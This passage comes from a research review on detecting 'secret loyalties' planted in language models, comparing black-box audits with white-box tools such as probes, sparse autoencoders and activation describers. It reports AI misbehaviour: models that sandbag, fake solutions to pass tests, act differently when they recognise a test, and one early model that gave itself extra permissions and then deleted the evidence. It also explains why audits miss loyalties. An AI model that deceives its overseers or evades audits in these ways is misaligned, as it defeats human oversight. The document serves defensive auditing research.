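| 4 | The principal, but not the activation condition | 3–6% per model; 0–17% per technique | Scores close to those of ordinary models |
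| 5 | Both | 5–17% per model; 0–33% per technique | Loyalty appeared in 40% (1.5B), 50% (7B) and 40% (32B) |

The zeros at level 3 occurred even though the auditor already had the activation condition. The question techniques mostly ask the model to describe its loyalty and don't recreate the situation in which the loyalty would show. Petri does act out situations, but at level 3 it had to guess the politician, and the models refused extreme users who supported any other politician.

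The researchers counted an answer as a detection only if it named A, gave the right condition and described the right behaviour. They had reason to be strict, because models under this sort of pressure often make up hidden loyalties, and 35 of the 106 answers that the automatic judge flagged were false alarms. But the count leaves out partial answers, which would interest a real investigator. If a model kept finishing the sentence "My loyalty is to" with the same name, and an ordinary model didn't, that would be a good reason to look closer.

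The question techniques never produced a detection on the ordinary Qwen models, at any level. A detection from them is therefore some evidence of a secret loyalty, though detections were rare.

### Ordinary models that look loyal

Petri's results are less clear. At level 5, the ordinary 1.5B model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 audits (70%), while the loyal version did so in 8 of 20 (40%). The difference could be chance, but it doesn't help an auditor pick out the loyal model.

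In a post about the study, Lamerton and Roger explain that the loyal behaviour consists of helping with a user's request, and that weaker models often help when they should refuse. Petri had instructions to play an angry supporter of A, so the help it got from a weak model was help for A. Lamerton and Roger found the 32B model's loyal answers easier to tie to A in particular than those of the smaller models.

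Petri's automatic scores, which cover things like whether the transcript is concerning and whether the model facilitated terrorism, did little to distinguish loyal models from ordinary ones. At levels 1 to 4, the scores were about the same for both. Even at level 5, they did not consistently separate the loyal 7B model from the ordinary one, and the researchers saw the difference only when they read the transcripts. They left the 1.5B pair out of this comparison because its scores were too noisy.

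### Limits of the study

Lamerton and Roger say their samples were small. With 30 answers per technique and 20 Petri audits per level, the margins of error are wide, and several differences of interest fall within them. Their largest model is also far smaller than a frontier model, and they call for the same work on more capable models.

The loyalty was also weak outside the kind of conversation the models had learned from. It showed in about 70% of the researchers' prepared conversations but in only 40–50% of Petri's at level 5, where Petri had full instructions on how to bring it out. Three further versions of the 7B model, trained with a smaller share of planted examples, showed it in 55.5% to 64.5% of the prepared conversations but in only three of 300 Petri audits, all at level 5 and all from one version.

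This weakness makes the zeros harder to interpret. Some of Petri's failures may reflect a weak loyalty rather than a weak audit, because a disposition that seldom activates in a realistic conversation would seldom activate for a real user either. An attacker would want a more dependable loyalty, which should be easier to provoke once an auditor has the right scenario. The researchers expect that a well-resourced attacker could make the loyalty more dependable, and they think the threat would then be more serious than their results suggest.

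### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose a model reveals its loyalty in a fraction r of its answers. The chance of seeing nothing in n independent answers is

(1 − r)^n

Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably plausible after a score of zero. For 30 answers, that rate is 9.5%, so a technique that scored 0 out of 30 may still work nearly one time in ten. For all 150 answers at one level, it is 2%. The true limits are somewhat higher because the answers were not really independent. Each batch of 30 came from asking ten questions three times each.

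More answers would tighten the upper limit on the rate of disloyal behaviour without making it much more informative, because the rate depends on the questions as well as the model. The loyal 7B model revealed nothing in 150 answers at level 3, but it showed its loyalty in about 70% of conversations that acted out the condition with the right politician. An auditor who reported that this model's rate of disloyal behaviour was "below 2%" would be badly wrong, even though the figure is correct for those 150 answers.

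Even with the right principal and the right condition, a small number of audits can miss a loyalty that shows only occasionally.

| How often the loyalty shows in a correctly aimed audit | Chance that 20 audits all miss it | Audits needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | under 0.01% | 6 |
| 15% | 4% | 19 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 3% | 54% | 99 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

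Twenty audits are therefore plenty to detect a loyalty like those in the main test models, which showed in 40% or more of Petri's level 5 audits. But they would miss a loyalty that shows 3% of the time more often than not. For some principals, 3% would be enough if the model takes part in millions of conversations or if one well-placed act of sabotage would achieve their aim.

### Sweeping through principals and conditions

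The audits worked best when the researchers supplied both the principal and the condition, so Lamerton and Roger suggest listing possible principals and activation conditions, auditing the model for every pair as though that pair were correct, and comparing the results. Under any one condition, the other names on the list act as matched controls. If the model helps an extreme supporter of one politician far more readily than it helps equally extreme supporters of similar politicians, generally weak safeguards can't explain the difference.

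They tested part of this on the 7B model by replacing A with four other politicians in the level 5 audits. Petri scored A higher than the others on three of its four measures. The question techniques also detected more for A, in 18% of answers compared with 4–8% for the others. When they repeated the Petri comparison at level 4, without the condition, A no longer stood out. So an auditor who tests the right name in the wrong circumstances is likely to pass over it.

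The natural list to work through would be Banerjee's list of candidate principals, which has about 25 high-priority names and up to 2,000 in all. He also expects loyalty to a particular person to produce fairly predictable kinds of misbehaviour, which realistic tests could provoke.

The number of audits in a sweep is the number of principals times the number of conditions times the number of runs for each principal-condition pair. With 40 conditions and 20 runs per pair, 25 principals require 20,000 audits, 500 require 400,000, and 2,000 require 1.6 million.

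A brute-force search seems computationally feasible for a frontier company with 25 names to check, although Lamerton and Roger call it prohibitive even for a moderately broad set of candidates. Petri needs only minutes of human work to set up a test, and Anthropic's monitoring systems already flag around 100,000 transcripts a week. Reading the transcripts is harder, because the automatic scores missed differences that people noticed. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year, to read 20,000 of them. Reading 1.6 million would take 133,000 hours, which is impractical.

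A large sweep also produces false alarms. If the auditor flags any pair whose result would occur by chance no more than one time in a hundred, the smaller sweep of 1,000 pairs would produce about ten false alarms, and the larger sweep of 80,000 pairs about 800. The auditor can repeat flagged pairs with fresh conversations, which takes little work for ten pairs. The false alarms most likely to survive repetition are those where a model with no secret loyalty really does favour somebody, such as its maker's chief executive, and the auditor still has to work out why the model has that preference.

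The estimate of 40 conditions is the least certain number in the calculation, because Banerjee's argument limits the number of principals much more than the number of conditions. The condition in Lamerton and Roger's models required that the user have extreme tendencies, want to do something in the real world that would help A, and seem to be a real user, not a researcher. Covering every combination of just ten yes-or-no features of a conversation would take 1,024 conditions. With 25 principals and 20 runs, that makes 512,000 audits. No such list could cover a loyalty that is triggered by a password.

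Still, the conditions can't be completely arbitrary if the loyalty is to be useful. Someone who wants help with an election, a procurement decision or the training of the next model needs the loyalty to show in those situations, and an auditor can think of them too. Lamerton and Roger suggest ranking principals by how likely they are to try to instil a loyalty, and shortening the list of conditions by grouping similar ones. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of their position paper, Kwon and his co-authors similarly recommend testing a prioritised set of principals, each against matched controls, in scenarios where that principal's interests are at stake.

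A secret loyalty is easier to find if the model also favours politicians similar to the one it serves. Lamerton and Roger built a fourth, less selective 7B model, which encouraged extreme supporters of other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, though the true figure may be nearer 13 because the judge over-reported. It did this most with politicians who resembled A, including in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them, and in none of the 11 about the politician least like A. An auditor could test such a model with one politician from each camp, then concentrate on the camp that got a reaction. The main test models hardly ever encouraged extreme supporters of other politicians, so an auditor would need to name the exact politician.

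The list of insiders to test is long, but this is partly offset because favouritism towards an obscure insider is easier to recognise as suspicious. An untampered model's answers show opinions about heads of state and famous executives, but they should not favour an engineer unknown to the public. If they did so repeatedly, the auditor would hardly need a control. However, it is harder to decide what would count as favouring an obscure engineer, and in what kind of task, than it is for a politician.

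### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves in an audit as it does in real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often recognise when someone is evaluating them. Their benchmark measures how reliably models do this and how easily they can spot particular tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the ability grows with model size, so the results from small Qwen models are a doubtful guide to larger ones.

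A model's ability to recognise tests especially weakens evidence about loyalties, because whoever plants a loyalty has good reason to want it dormant during an audit. Suppose a loyalty shows in 40% of correctly aimed conversations that the model believes are real, and in none that it believes are tests. If the model recognises nine in ten of the auditor's correctly aimed conversations as tests, the loyalty will show in only 4% of them, and an auditor who runs 20 will miss it 44% of the time. If the model recognises all of them, no number of conversations will reveal the loyalty.

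The 2026 findings are mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour in practice. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* cites Anthropic's own reports on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which reducing the models' awareness of the test increased misaligned behaviour. In some other models, lower awareness went with less concerning behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models state that they are in a test, it has little effect on what they do. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who treat recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it as separate abilities that vary independently.

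The reassuring results come from models that, as far as anyone knows, weren't trained to hide anything, so those results don't show what a model would do if someone had trained it to behave well when tested. In another experiment cited there, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so this kind of training is possible. They could make it behave during tests as it did with real users only by adjusting its internal activations, which a black-box auditor can't do.

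*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside organisation that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The model frequently stated that it was being tested, which led the organisation to consider its own evaluations unreliable. If the model had recognised the tests without saying so, the organisation would not have had this evidence of the problem.

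A model may recognize that Petri is testing it. Another AI model invents everything the tested model sees, including the users, the system prompt and the replies from software tools, and the imitation is often imperfect. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, added measures to make recognition less likely, along with 70 new scenarios. Petri 3.0 followed in May with an add-on called Dish, which Anthropic says can run a test with the model's real system prompt and the real software that surrounds it in use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built its own set-up on top of Petri to imitate a coding agent at work inside an AI company.

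Such changes help, but only partly. In a study on Anthropic's research blog, Anthropic Fellows gave the auditing agent real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The audits' average realism score, a "win rate", rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which the tested models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. This could mean that recognition had not been distorting the results much. It could equally mean that the models still recognised the more realistic audits, in which case the results may still be distorted.

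The best material for detecting a secret loyalty would be real work that happens to affect a principal's interests, with only the name changed between versions. For example, an auditor could take a real procurement file and swap one supplier for another of similar standing. That makes the test much less artificial, but extreme scenarios like the one in Lamerton and Roger's study are hard to present as ordinary work.

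### Other test models

Other researchers have built test models, mostly with hidden behaviours other than loyalty. A few months before Lamerton and Roger's study, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. The models do not admit to these behaviours when asked directly.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), another team, checked that AuditBench models showed the intended behaviour before using them in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They compared the models with the ordinary 14-billion-weight model they came from, using criteria fixed in advance. They kept seven, but not the model with a secret loyalty to Russian state interests, although the graders knew what to look for, such as advice against NATO expansion or in favour of easing sanctions.

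Perhaps the loyalty was too faint to distinguish from an ordinary model's range of opinions, or the questions failed to bring it out. In either case, a detection rate measured on such a model would be weak evidence of how often an audit would catch a loyalty strong enough to be useful to anyone. Before counting a miss as an audit's failure, researchers need to show that the model had a detectable loyalty, as Lamerton and Roger did with their 200 prepared conversations.

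Kane and colleagues also built five pairs of smaller models. One model in each pair had a hidden fault, such as flattery or leaving out obvious risks, that appeared only when its instructions suggested nobody would review its answers. They tried ten attacks on every model and collected 100 answers per attack. Half the attacks supplied the opening of the reply, and half asked the model to play a character other than an assistant. The tampered and clean models showed the faults at indistinguishable rates. The faults were not loyalties, but the result agrees with Lamerton and Roger's and comes from samples more than three times as large.

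Their alternative is to let the auditor retrain the model slightly. They fine-tune a copy on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of the adjustable weights to change, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour hidden learns it more readily than one that doesn't. This method separated all five tampered models from their clean counterparts, and all seven AuditBench models from the ordinary one. In an unmodified Qwen model with 35 billion weights, 5% of them free to change, training on false claims of having run code recovered 64% of the effect of unrestricted training. The same restricted training recovered none of the effect for angry outbursts or for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that earlier searches had not found in the model.

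With this method, an auditor looking for loyalties need not guess the activation condition. The auditor would do a series of retraining runs for each principal and a few matched controls, rather than test every principal under every condition. But Kane and colleagues did not test the method on any loyalty, and they caution that they haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. It would also need careful controls, since a model may learn to favour a politician quickly just because its training data already contained a lot of praise for him. Outside auditors would need the developer to allow this limited fine-tuning, which some companies could offer by adapting their existing fine-tuning services.

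### Broader loyalties

Nobody has published a black-box audit of a model that looks in every task for opportunities to serve its principal. In November 2026, *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a project description from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, still listed the breadth of planted loyalties as a topic to explore, along with trying detection methods on test models and frontier models.

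If a loyalty were always active, the auditor would have no rare condition to find and could collect many comparable decisions, such as which of two similar bids to recommend, with the principal's name in half of them and a control's name in the other half. A small preference would take many decisions to detect. If an ordinary model chooses each option 50% of the time and the loyal one chooses its principal 55% of the time, the auditor needs about 1,600 decisions in each half for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the loyal model chooses its principal 52% of the time, the auditor needs about 9,800.

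Those numbers are feasible for an automated test, and much smaller than a sweep of 1.6 million audits. However, Lehr and colleagues also found a preference of roughly a few points when untampered models rated options linked to their own makers. A result of 55% would therefore be good evidence that the model favours someone, but very little evidence about whether anybody intended it.

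## Experiments that also examine the model's internals

An auditor who has a model's weights can run the model and record its activations, which sometimes contain information missing from its answers. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors with this kind of access could uncover a model's hidden objective. One group gave a model the objective, and four other teams tried to find it without knowing how the first group had trained the model.

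### A blind game with four teams

The model was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which grade answers automatically during reinforcement learning. It exploited the systematic errors it had learned that reward models make, even where users would have preferred a different answer, and it concealed that it was doing so. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes dozens of odd habits that followed from this objective, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips.

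The chocolate was only a symptom of the objective, so a team that noticed it still had to work out what connected it to the tips. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger add that methods based on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into nameable parts, could recover the objective. They also report that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

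The game is good evidence for giving auditors more than chat access to a model. It doesn't show how much access to the internals helped, because the successful teams could also read the training data. The objective was also easier to find by chance than a narrow loyalty would be. It affected recipes and computer code, so every team had odd behavior to start from.

A later game at Britain's AISI went worse for the auditors. Jordan Taylor and colleagues had one team train models to underperform on purpose (sandbagging) and another team try to identify them. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of ten detection methods, including probes that read the models' activations, reliably identified the sandbagging models.

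### Agents in place of the human teams

Games with human teams are hard to repeat because people who know the answer can't play again. In July 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents investigate Marks's model instead. AuditBench, the collection of 56 test models with 14 hidden behaviours, extends this approach so that researchers can compare tools.

In AuditBench the investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. In every experiment it can hold ordinary conversations with the model under test and use one other tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens (fragments of text), it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeds if any of them is right. This rule is generous, since a real auditor would also have to deal with the wrong guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the test 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

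| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts and summaries from Petri, the automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A second AI writes many openings of plain text, and the tested model continues them | 58.0% |
| A second AI sets up many conversations, and the tested model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes many questions along with the first words of the reply | 51.6% |
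| Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. The best tools that use its internals were activation oracles, which describe activations in English, and one method of adjusting activations to elicit confessions. Each beat plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

The training method used on the test models affected the agents' success at least as much as the choice of tool did. On the easiest group to audit, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on average across tools. They succeeded in 46.9% of runs with the five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% with plain conversation. On the hardest group, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. On the models with the stronger training against confessing, agents did slightly worse with white-box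 tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues think the agent was partly at fault. On one model, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue to the model's hidden habit of faking solutions to pass tests. The agent still kept asking general questions about puzzles. Agents given Petri's summaries spent their time on ideas from them and missed behaviours they would otherwise have found. A more capable investigator might well do better, and an experienced human probably would.

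Examining the internals helped in some cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. For one version of these models, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 with sparse autoencoders and in 14 with activation oracles. It did so in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

These results don't contradict Marks's, because his successful teams were people with access to the training data, while the agent in AuditBench gets no training data.

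### Probes

While a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that takes one such list and estimates the probability of something the auditor cares about. The most common kind computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The auditor collects examples with known labels, such as honest and dishonest answers, and adjusts w and b until the probe separates them. The probe can then score new answers at very little cost.

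In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that simple probes could detect when models with planted backdoors, known as sleeper agents, were about to misbehave. A secret loyalty would be harder to detect, and Lamerton and Roger consider it an open question whether the result carries over to models trained to deceive under adversarial pressure. An auditor looking for an unknown loyalty also has no examples of it to train a probe on. Recent work has therefore focused on detecting lies in general, since a secretly loyal model would presumably have to lie if asked about its loyalty.

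Lie detection looked unpromising in June 2026. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors at AISI. Across 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights, all four worked reasonably well when the models were instructed to lie, and they worked better on more capable models. The researchers then tested 13 models that had learned to lie through training, about things such as their belief that the user was a woman. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. Two older detectors, one of them a probe, scored 0.52 and 0.50, and the researchers' new probe scored 0.65.

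An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning did much better, scoring 0.82. But the researchers had chosen models that discuss their secrets in that reasoning, which made the judge's task easier. They also checked a widely cited earlier result, in which a probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. After they corrected a calibration error, the share of lies it caught fell to 73.2%.

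Hollinsworth and colleagues reached a far more favourable result in October. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the final reply contained a statement the model had reason to know was false. Their largest probe reads activations from six layers and many tokens at once. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one.

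In a sabotage test, an AI agent worked on an ordinary task, and in some runs it was also instructed to pursue a hidden side task. The best probe scored 98.7% on one set of such tasks and 98.0% on another. The strongest AI monitors that read only the agent's actions scored 97.7% and 97.6% and cost far more to run.

Another test more closely resembles secret loyalty. Two models deny having a certain hidden goal in exactly the same words, but only one is lying, so reading the answers can't reveal which one. The probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes are highly effective in the setting where Cooney and colleagues' detectors had mostly failed. Their probes probably worked better because they were larger and trained on more varied data, although most of that data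 is artificial, and the probed models had written almost none of it.

If these rates held for loyalties, auditors could use the probe to shorten the list of candidate principals. They could ask the model whether it secretly favours each candidate in turn, supply the answer "No", and score the activations with the probe, without having to guess the activation condition. Of 2,000 candidates, the probe would wrongly flag about 60, and it would flag the true principal with a probability of 94%. Running the long sweep from the previous section on about 61 names would take roughly 49,000 audits instead of 1.6 million.

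A flag on its own would still be weak evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is loyal to one of 25 candidates, or 0.2% for each. After a flag, the probability for the flagged name is

(0.002 × 0.94) / (0.002 × 0.94 + 0.998 × 0.03) ≈ 6%

The calculation assumes that errors on different names are unrelated, but they may not be. For example, a probe might react to famous names or to politics.

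The more serious assumption is that the model represents its own loyalty. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has a harmful goal but too little awareness of it to report it, even when honest. A model that rates one company's bids a little too highly may deny favouring anyone without representing that denial as false, in which case a lie detector would not catch it.

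They also describe a weak hope, that lie detectors will be useful alongside other tools, and a strong hope, that detectors will support confident claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G". In June they judged the strong hope well out of reach. The October results improve the outlook, but neither team trained a model specifically to evade its probes, as an informed insider might try to do.

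### Sparse autoencoders

A probe gives an answer to a question that the auditor has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when the auditor doesn't have a question yet. It approximates each list of activations as a sum of fixed patterns, called features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern that the autoencoder learned from a large amount of text, and each f is the strength of that pattern at this moment. There are very many patterns, but training forces nearly all the strengths to be zero at any one time, so the auditor sees a short list of active patterns.

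The features have no names at first, so researchers, usually with the help of another AI, read the texts in which a feature is active and write a label such as "competitive programming" or "criticism of government". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls this labelling the slowest and least reliable stage.

An auditor could look for a loyalty by giving the model ordinary tasks and checking for active features that seem unrelated to them. A feature for a particular politician would be unremarkable in a conversation about elections, but interesting if it became active whenever the model compared bids for a road-building contract with no obvious connection to him. Features for concealment or flattery might also help the auditor find tasks where a loyalty affects the model's behavior.

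The tool gave AuditBench's agents little help, possibly in part because its autoencoder was trained on the ordinary Llama model, before anyone planted the hidden behaviours. If a loyalty combines patterns the ordinary model already had, there may be no single feature that corresponds to it. An auditor of a frontier model could train a new autoencoder on the suspect model, but its features might still split the loyalty into parts that each look harmless.

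### Comparison with an earlier checkpoint

If the auditor has a copy of the model from before a suspect stage of training, the two copies can process the same text. Subtracting one set of activations from the other shows what the training changed:

Δ = h(after) − h(before)

Julian Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning leaves a readable trace in the difference between a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning, even on unrelated text. In one version of the method, the auditor averages this difference over the first few tokens of 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and translates the result into words. If the model had been fine-tuned to be loyal to someone, the words might include that person's name, party or country. Minder's team gave such differences to an AI agent, which identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than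 agents that could only question the model.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests of a related method, which puts activation differences into English. The method revealed the secret word for most of the models that had learned to conceal one. It was worse than the best existing methods at detecting emergent misalignment, but better than a black-box baseline.

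These successes involve models that learned one thing in their last stage of training. Between two checkpoints of a frontier model, the developer may have changed its coding, manners, refusals and factual knowledge, and the difference between the checkpoints reflects all of these changes. References to many politicians might appear in it for innocent reasons. Closely spaced checkpoints would help, because each difference would cover less training.

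The comparison also depends on the earlier copy being clean. Shenoy and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't, using a tool that prompts fine-tuned models to report what they have learned. Models reported a hidden behaviour in 22% or 26% of answers, depending on the behaviour, when it was added after the researchers built the tool. The rates were 8% and 10% when the behaviour was already present in the model they built the tool on. An insider who inserted a loyalty early would similarly make it harder to detect by comparing later checkpoints.

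### Models that describe another model's activations

Since 2024, researchers have also trained AI models to translate activations into ordinary English. An activation oracle answers questions about a set of activations it receives as input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that needs no human labels. One model writes an English description of the activations, and a second model tries to reconstruct them from that description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

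Anthropic already uses these descriptions when it audits models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives two examples. While training Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about how someone would grade its work, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer and then deleted the evidence. According to the descriptions, the deletion was an attempt to avoid detection.

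The same tool can help detect when a model recognises a test without saying so, which a black-box auditor would miss. Anthropic found signs of such awareness in fewer than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

Secret loyalties may also suit this approach especially well. Much of what a description of the model's internals reveals is already in the text the model was processing, where an auditor could read it. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reading the internals can do better than reading the transcript only for secrets that a model acquired in fine-tuning and that never appear in its conversations.

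Auditors may not need to rebuild their describers for every suspect copy of a model. An experiment in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied describers built for the original, unaltered models to twelve models that had each learned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the word that the model was concealing at 14% to 27% of positions in the text, and one of the other models' words at no more than 2.8%.

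Bazzani and Mossing say that the descriptions often contain significant hallucinations. They reduced the number of false claims by rewarding verifiable ones for a short period at the end of training, but doing so for longer made the descriptions vague. Describing every token of a long transcript also takes too much computation, so the auditor has to choose where to look or average the activations over longer stretches. Averaging made secret words harder to find but at first made fabricated facts easier to find.

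Shenoy and colleagues train a small set of extra weights, called an introspection adapter, on several hundred models with known behaviours. Attaching the adapter to a new model leads that model to report its own behaviours. With the adapter, AuditBench's agent succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% for the next-best method in their comparison and 44% for the best earlier white-box method. The lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues retrained some AuditBench models after finding an error in the training data, and the best black-box tool reaches 58% in their current results.

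Shenoy's team also tried the adapter on a public replica of Marks's model, which has 52 trained habits. With the adapter, the model's answers described 16 of them, compared with 2 without it, but never included the objective that connected them. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty might similarly get a list of favours without the name of the person they benefit.

Adapters also report behaviours that don't exist, especially when attached to a model without any planted behaviour. On the two sandbagging models from AISI's game, the adapter reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, but it also did so in 15.8% of answers from models that weren't sandbagging. An auditor with comparison models could use that difference, but one without them would find the reports hard to interpret. The method seems to work better on larger models. On behaviours similar to those the adapter had learned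 from, accuracy rose from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion.

### Knowing about a politician and serving him

A secret word is a convenient target because an ordinary model would not normally represent "moon" during a conversation about tax. Finding that a model represents a politician, however, would not show that it serves him. Any large model was trained on thousands of articles about a head of government and will represent him distinctly from his rivals. Even if nobody had tampered with the model, a probe could recognise conversations about him almost perfectly, a sparse autoencoder could have a feature for him, and a description could mention him by name.

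The auditor has to show that the representation changes what the model does in situations where the politician's identity shouldn't matter. For example, the auditor might ask whether the model would have recommended the same contractor if someone else had owned the firm.

Bazzani and Mossing tested how well a judge could answer questions of this kind from descriptions of a model's activations. They gave the model 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again, to learn whether the square had misled it. The judge then tried to determine this from the description alone. Its accuracy improved early in the describer's training, but neither longer training nor the improvements that helped on most other tests raised it further.

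A study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that several methods of reading activations were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. One possible reason is that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, auditors probably couldn't determine a loyalty's effect on behaviour from the activations in a single conversation, however good their tools.

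The alternative is to change something and watch the result. An auditor could start with pairs of tasks that differ only in whether they involve the suspected principal A or a matched control B. Comparing activations within the pairs gives a component associated with each. The auditor then removes A's component while the model is working and measures

effect(A) = P(model favours A) − P(model favours A with the component removed)

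and does the same for B. In an ordinary model, removing information about either person might change the answers slightly, and by similar amounts. A much larger effect for A on tasks such as procurement or code review would be evidence that the model uses the information to favour him. Repeating the measurement on an earlier checkpoint would show whether the effect appeared during a particular stage of training.

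The auditor could also strengthen A's component instead of removing it. This might bring out a loyalty without its activation condition, which is the main thing black-box auditors lack. However, changing activations artificially can produce behaviour the model would never show otherwise. In AuditBench, adjusting models towards honesty often made them admit to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. A confession that appears only after such an adjustment is therefore poor evidence. A change in which bid the model recommends, compared with a matched control, is better evidence.

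Nobody appears to have published this experiment for loyalty to a person. It would add little if swapping the names in the task already revealed the favouritism. It would be most useful for loyalties that stay dormant in every scenario the auditor can write.

### White-box methods on a planted loyalty

Researchers have run white-box methods on at least one planted loyalty, though it was to a country rather than a person or faction. One of AuditBench's 14 behaviours is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues applied all their tools to these models, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, and Shenoy and colleagues later applied their adapter to them.

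The main success rates are averages over all 14 behaviours, most of which have nothing to do with loyalty, so they are a poor guide to how often a loyalty audit would succeed. The researchers also tuned their tools on six of the behaviours before the main tests, including the Russia loyalty, which should have made it easier to detect. The loyalty may be unusually weak, however. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama models displayed every planted behaviour more strongly than the untrained model did, but Kane and colleagues could not confirm the Russia loyalty in a smaller model from the same collection.

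The models that Lamerton and Roger built are the natural test models for loyalty to an individual. They favour one politician and refuse to help supporters of similar politicians, so the controls already exist. Lamerton and Roger audited them using the models' answers and a search of the training data. Applying a probe or comparing checkpoints would show whether white-box methods can identify the principal when the auditor starts with no name, a task on which black-box methods scored zero.

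### How closely test models resemble an insider's work

Detection rates from test models apply to real cases only if the two are similar, and several papers from 2026 give reasons to doubt that they are. The simplest reason is that the test models may not be hiding anything in the relevant sense. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight test models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model can learn to deny something without believing it is true. If that has happened, a lie detector that does not flag the denial is correct, and researchers who count this as a failure underestimate the detector.

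Training can also damage a test model in ways that affect the audit. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published test models that follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. They scored 85.7% of the original model's level on general conversation and 46.7% on the naturalness of their written reasoning. Some could no longer explain a decision at all, so asking them for an explanation would not help an auditor.

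Wang and colleagues tested the logit lens on 19 models from a second collection. This white-box tool translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they point towards. It revealed a model's planted habit better when the model had stayed closer to its original in general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The pattern was similar in new medical models with planted biases about patients' sex, age and race. Tests on models that have lost general knowledge may therefore understate how well the tool would work on an intact frontier model.

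Other side effects have the opposite effect and make planted behaviours easier to find. Minder's result about fine-tuning traces means an auditor may find a planted behaviour only because the researchers trained the model on little else. Sheshadri and colleagues list this as a limitation of AuditBench, since behaviours that arise more diffusely could be harder to find. An insider who mixed a small amount of poisoned data into a normal training run would probably leave a fainter trace. Adjusting the published success rates can't correct for both kinds of error at once, because the size of each varies by tool and model.

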